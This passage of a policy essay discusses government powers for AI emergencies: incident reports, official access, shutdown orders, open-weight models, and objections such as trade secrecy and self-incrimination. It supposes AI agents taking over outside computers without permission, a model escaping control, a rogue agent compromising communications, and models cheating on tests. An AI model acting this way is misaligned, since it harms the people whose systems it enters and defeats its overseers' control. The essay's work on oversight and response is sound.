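The test suggested earlier, whether an agent controls an outside computer without permission, can serve as that threshold for a report or a short suspension. But it cannot rank incidents by severity, because taking over the same account might cause no harm or might make an ambulance service fail. Officials would still need to use their judgement and get evidence from the developer before ordering anything more drastic.

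### Few officials who can use the access

A power of access is of little use unless officials understand what they are examining. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal to require testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if testing ran past a deadline. CAISI's staff and tools would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be.

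The American exercises, whose 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials, found the same shortage. Many participants noted that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and they were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange rapid help from the developers. The government needs both, because a developer's engineers know the model best but also have an employer to protect. The aviation practice of putting company specialists under an official investigator would suit this problem well.

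Governments may also send the wrong officials. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that cyber incident plans assume someone has compromised a computer system, whereas a model that escapes control causes harm through its own behaviour. Treating it as an ordinary cyberattack can leave the people who understand the model out of the response. The article also warns that most developers and AI safety experts do not know Australia's emergency managers, and should meet them before a crisis. A yearly drill would introduce them at little cost.

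Until governments have more experts, the simplest powers will be the most useful. A cyber agency can act on a list of server addresses within hours, but it may need weeks to learn anything from a model's weights.

### Customers who depend on the model

Stopping the unreleased model disrupts almost nothing because no customer uses it, which is a strong reason for early reports on tests. After release, the same model may be sorting patients in hundreds of hospitals, and an order that protects one hospital group could harm the others.

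Participants in the American exercises wanted to shut down the most dangerous systems without shutting down everything, but thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. They also wanted estimates of a shutdown's side effects. For a hosted model, the developer can do much of this preparation in advance by listing the customers in critical services and working out how to suspend other accounts first.

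Hospitals have to prepare too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent and that countries should invest in resilience. Gruetzemacher adds that officials are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know society can cope with the effects. If a hospital can dispatch ambulances by radio and paper, an emergency order is safer, and the hospital is also better protected from an attack. Lawmakers could reasonably require such a fallback wherever a critical service depends on a single model.

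### Released weights

In the second round of the European exercises, criminals could use another model as capable as FlowGPT that had few safeguards and whose weights anyone could download, so the officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer. No duty on a developer can fully solve this problem. A carmaker can recall a faulty car because the owner can bring it back, but a developer cannot retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied.

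The Kill Switch Act mostly leaves out open-weight models. It covers companies that offer AI through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", so a developer that only publishes weights may escape it. The bill's sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, cites hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" to justify the bill's urgency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Kill Switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

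This approach is sensible for shutdown orders but a mistake for incident reports and information demands, which remain useful after a developer publishes a model's weights. If these duties applied only to hosted models, a company could escape them by publishing the weights, which would also make the model harder to control.

Because nobody can recall a published model, the developer should settle the main safety questions before releasing it. If a test shows that the model will break into outside computers on its own, the developer should tell officials while it still holds the only copy.

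### Objections to the duties

Developers worry about trade secrets with good reason, since a rival could learn a great deal from their weights or training methods. Existing laws and bills offer some protection. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires Cal OES to restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know. The Kill Switch Act would exempt non-public information from federal and state freedom of information laws. These rules cannot prevent theft, but most emergency questions do not involve valuable secrets. Officials at hour 8 need to know where the file went and whether anything is still running, not how the company trained the model. Trade secrecy is therefore a strong objection to routine copying of weights, but not to a demand for one agent's logs.

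Another fear is that minor reports will bury the serious ones. The volume would be manageable if the definition leaves out everyday cheating in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If each sent one report a week, an office would receive 260 a year. At that rate, 50 companies would send 2,600, while NASA's aviation scheme receives about 100,000 a year. An urgent report could still sit unread in an inbox, so developers should phone in anything that is still happening and put minor events in a periodic summary.

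Self-incrimination is a more serious problem. A company has no constitutional right to withhold its records on this ground, but a frank report can still lead to a prosecution or a lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI sees a plausible argument that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, applies when a company's agents break into other computers. It wants Congress to extend the law explicitly to developers who recklessly cause such break-ins. That would be reasonable, but a developer's report at hour 0 could then be the first evidence that it had committed a crime.

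The limited safe harbour suggested earlier would reduce this fear. The Kill Switch Act offers much less protection, because Homeland Security would have to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine but could still impose the full amount.

Some experts support encouraging disclosure. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 American experts over three rounds about 11 kinds of measure. Incentives to find and disclose risks were one of the two most promising kinds, while mandatory audits and government restrictions were among the least promising. Opponents of compulsory duties can fairly cite this result, but the survey took place in January and February 2025, long before the July breach, and the experts were judging feasibility as well as desirability. Their doubts about compulsory measures may partly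 reflect low expectations of Congress.

Incentives alone would also fail to reach companies that prefer to keep quiet. California's law helps a little, because it forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A company has less to gain from hiding an incident if it expects its engineers to report it.

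Security specialists object that every official with access gives an intruder another person to impersonate or rob. Giving officials only temporary access, on the company's premises, largely answers this. Participants in one of the American exercises pointed out that officials would also need a separate, trusted channel for emergency messages, because a rogue agent would probably have compromised ordinary communications.

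Governments can also misuse these powers, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this a practical concern. The risk is small when a developer must only send a short report that an AI agent has entered a hospital's systems, but large when officials have unlimited power to demand conversations or suspend models. Time limits, written reasons and early court review therefore matter most for emergency orders and broad information demands.

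Officials may also fail to use their powers against a company they favour. In the European exercises, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against it meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. Courts usually cannot make a reluctant minister issue an order, though they can strike down a bad one.

Mengesha's proposed registry of emergency plans could help with both kinds of misuse. A public authority would describe possible crises, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each record in advance what they would do and when. Nobody has tested such a registry for AI, and a plan written for one crisis may not suit the next. But a minister who had promised to act when an AI agent entered a hospital's network would have to explain doing nothing when that happened, or suspending a model for some other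 reason.
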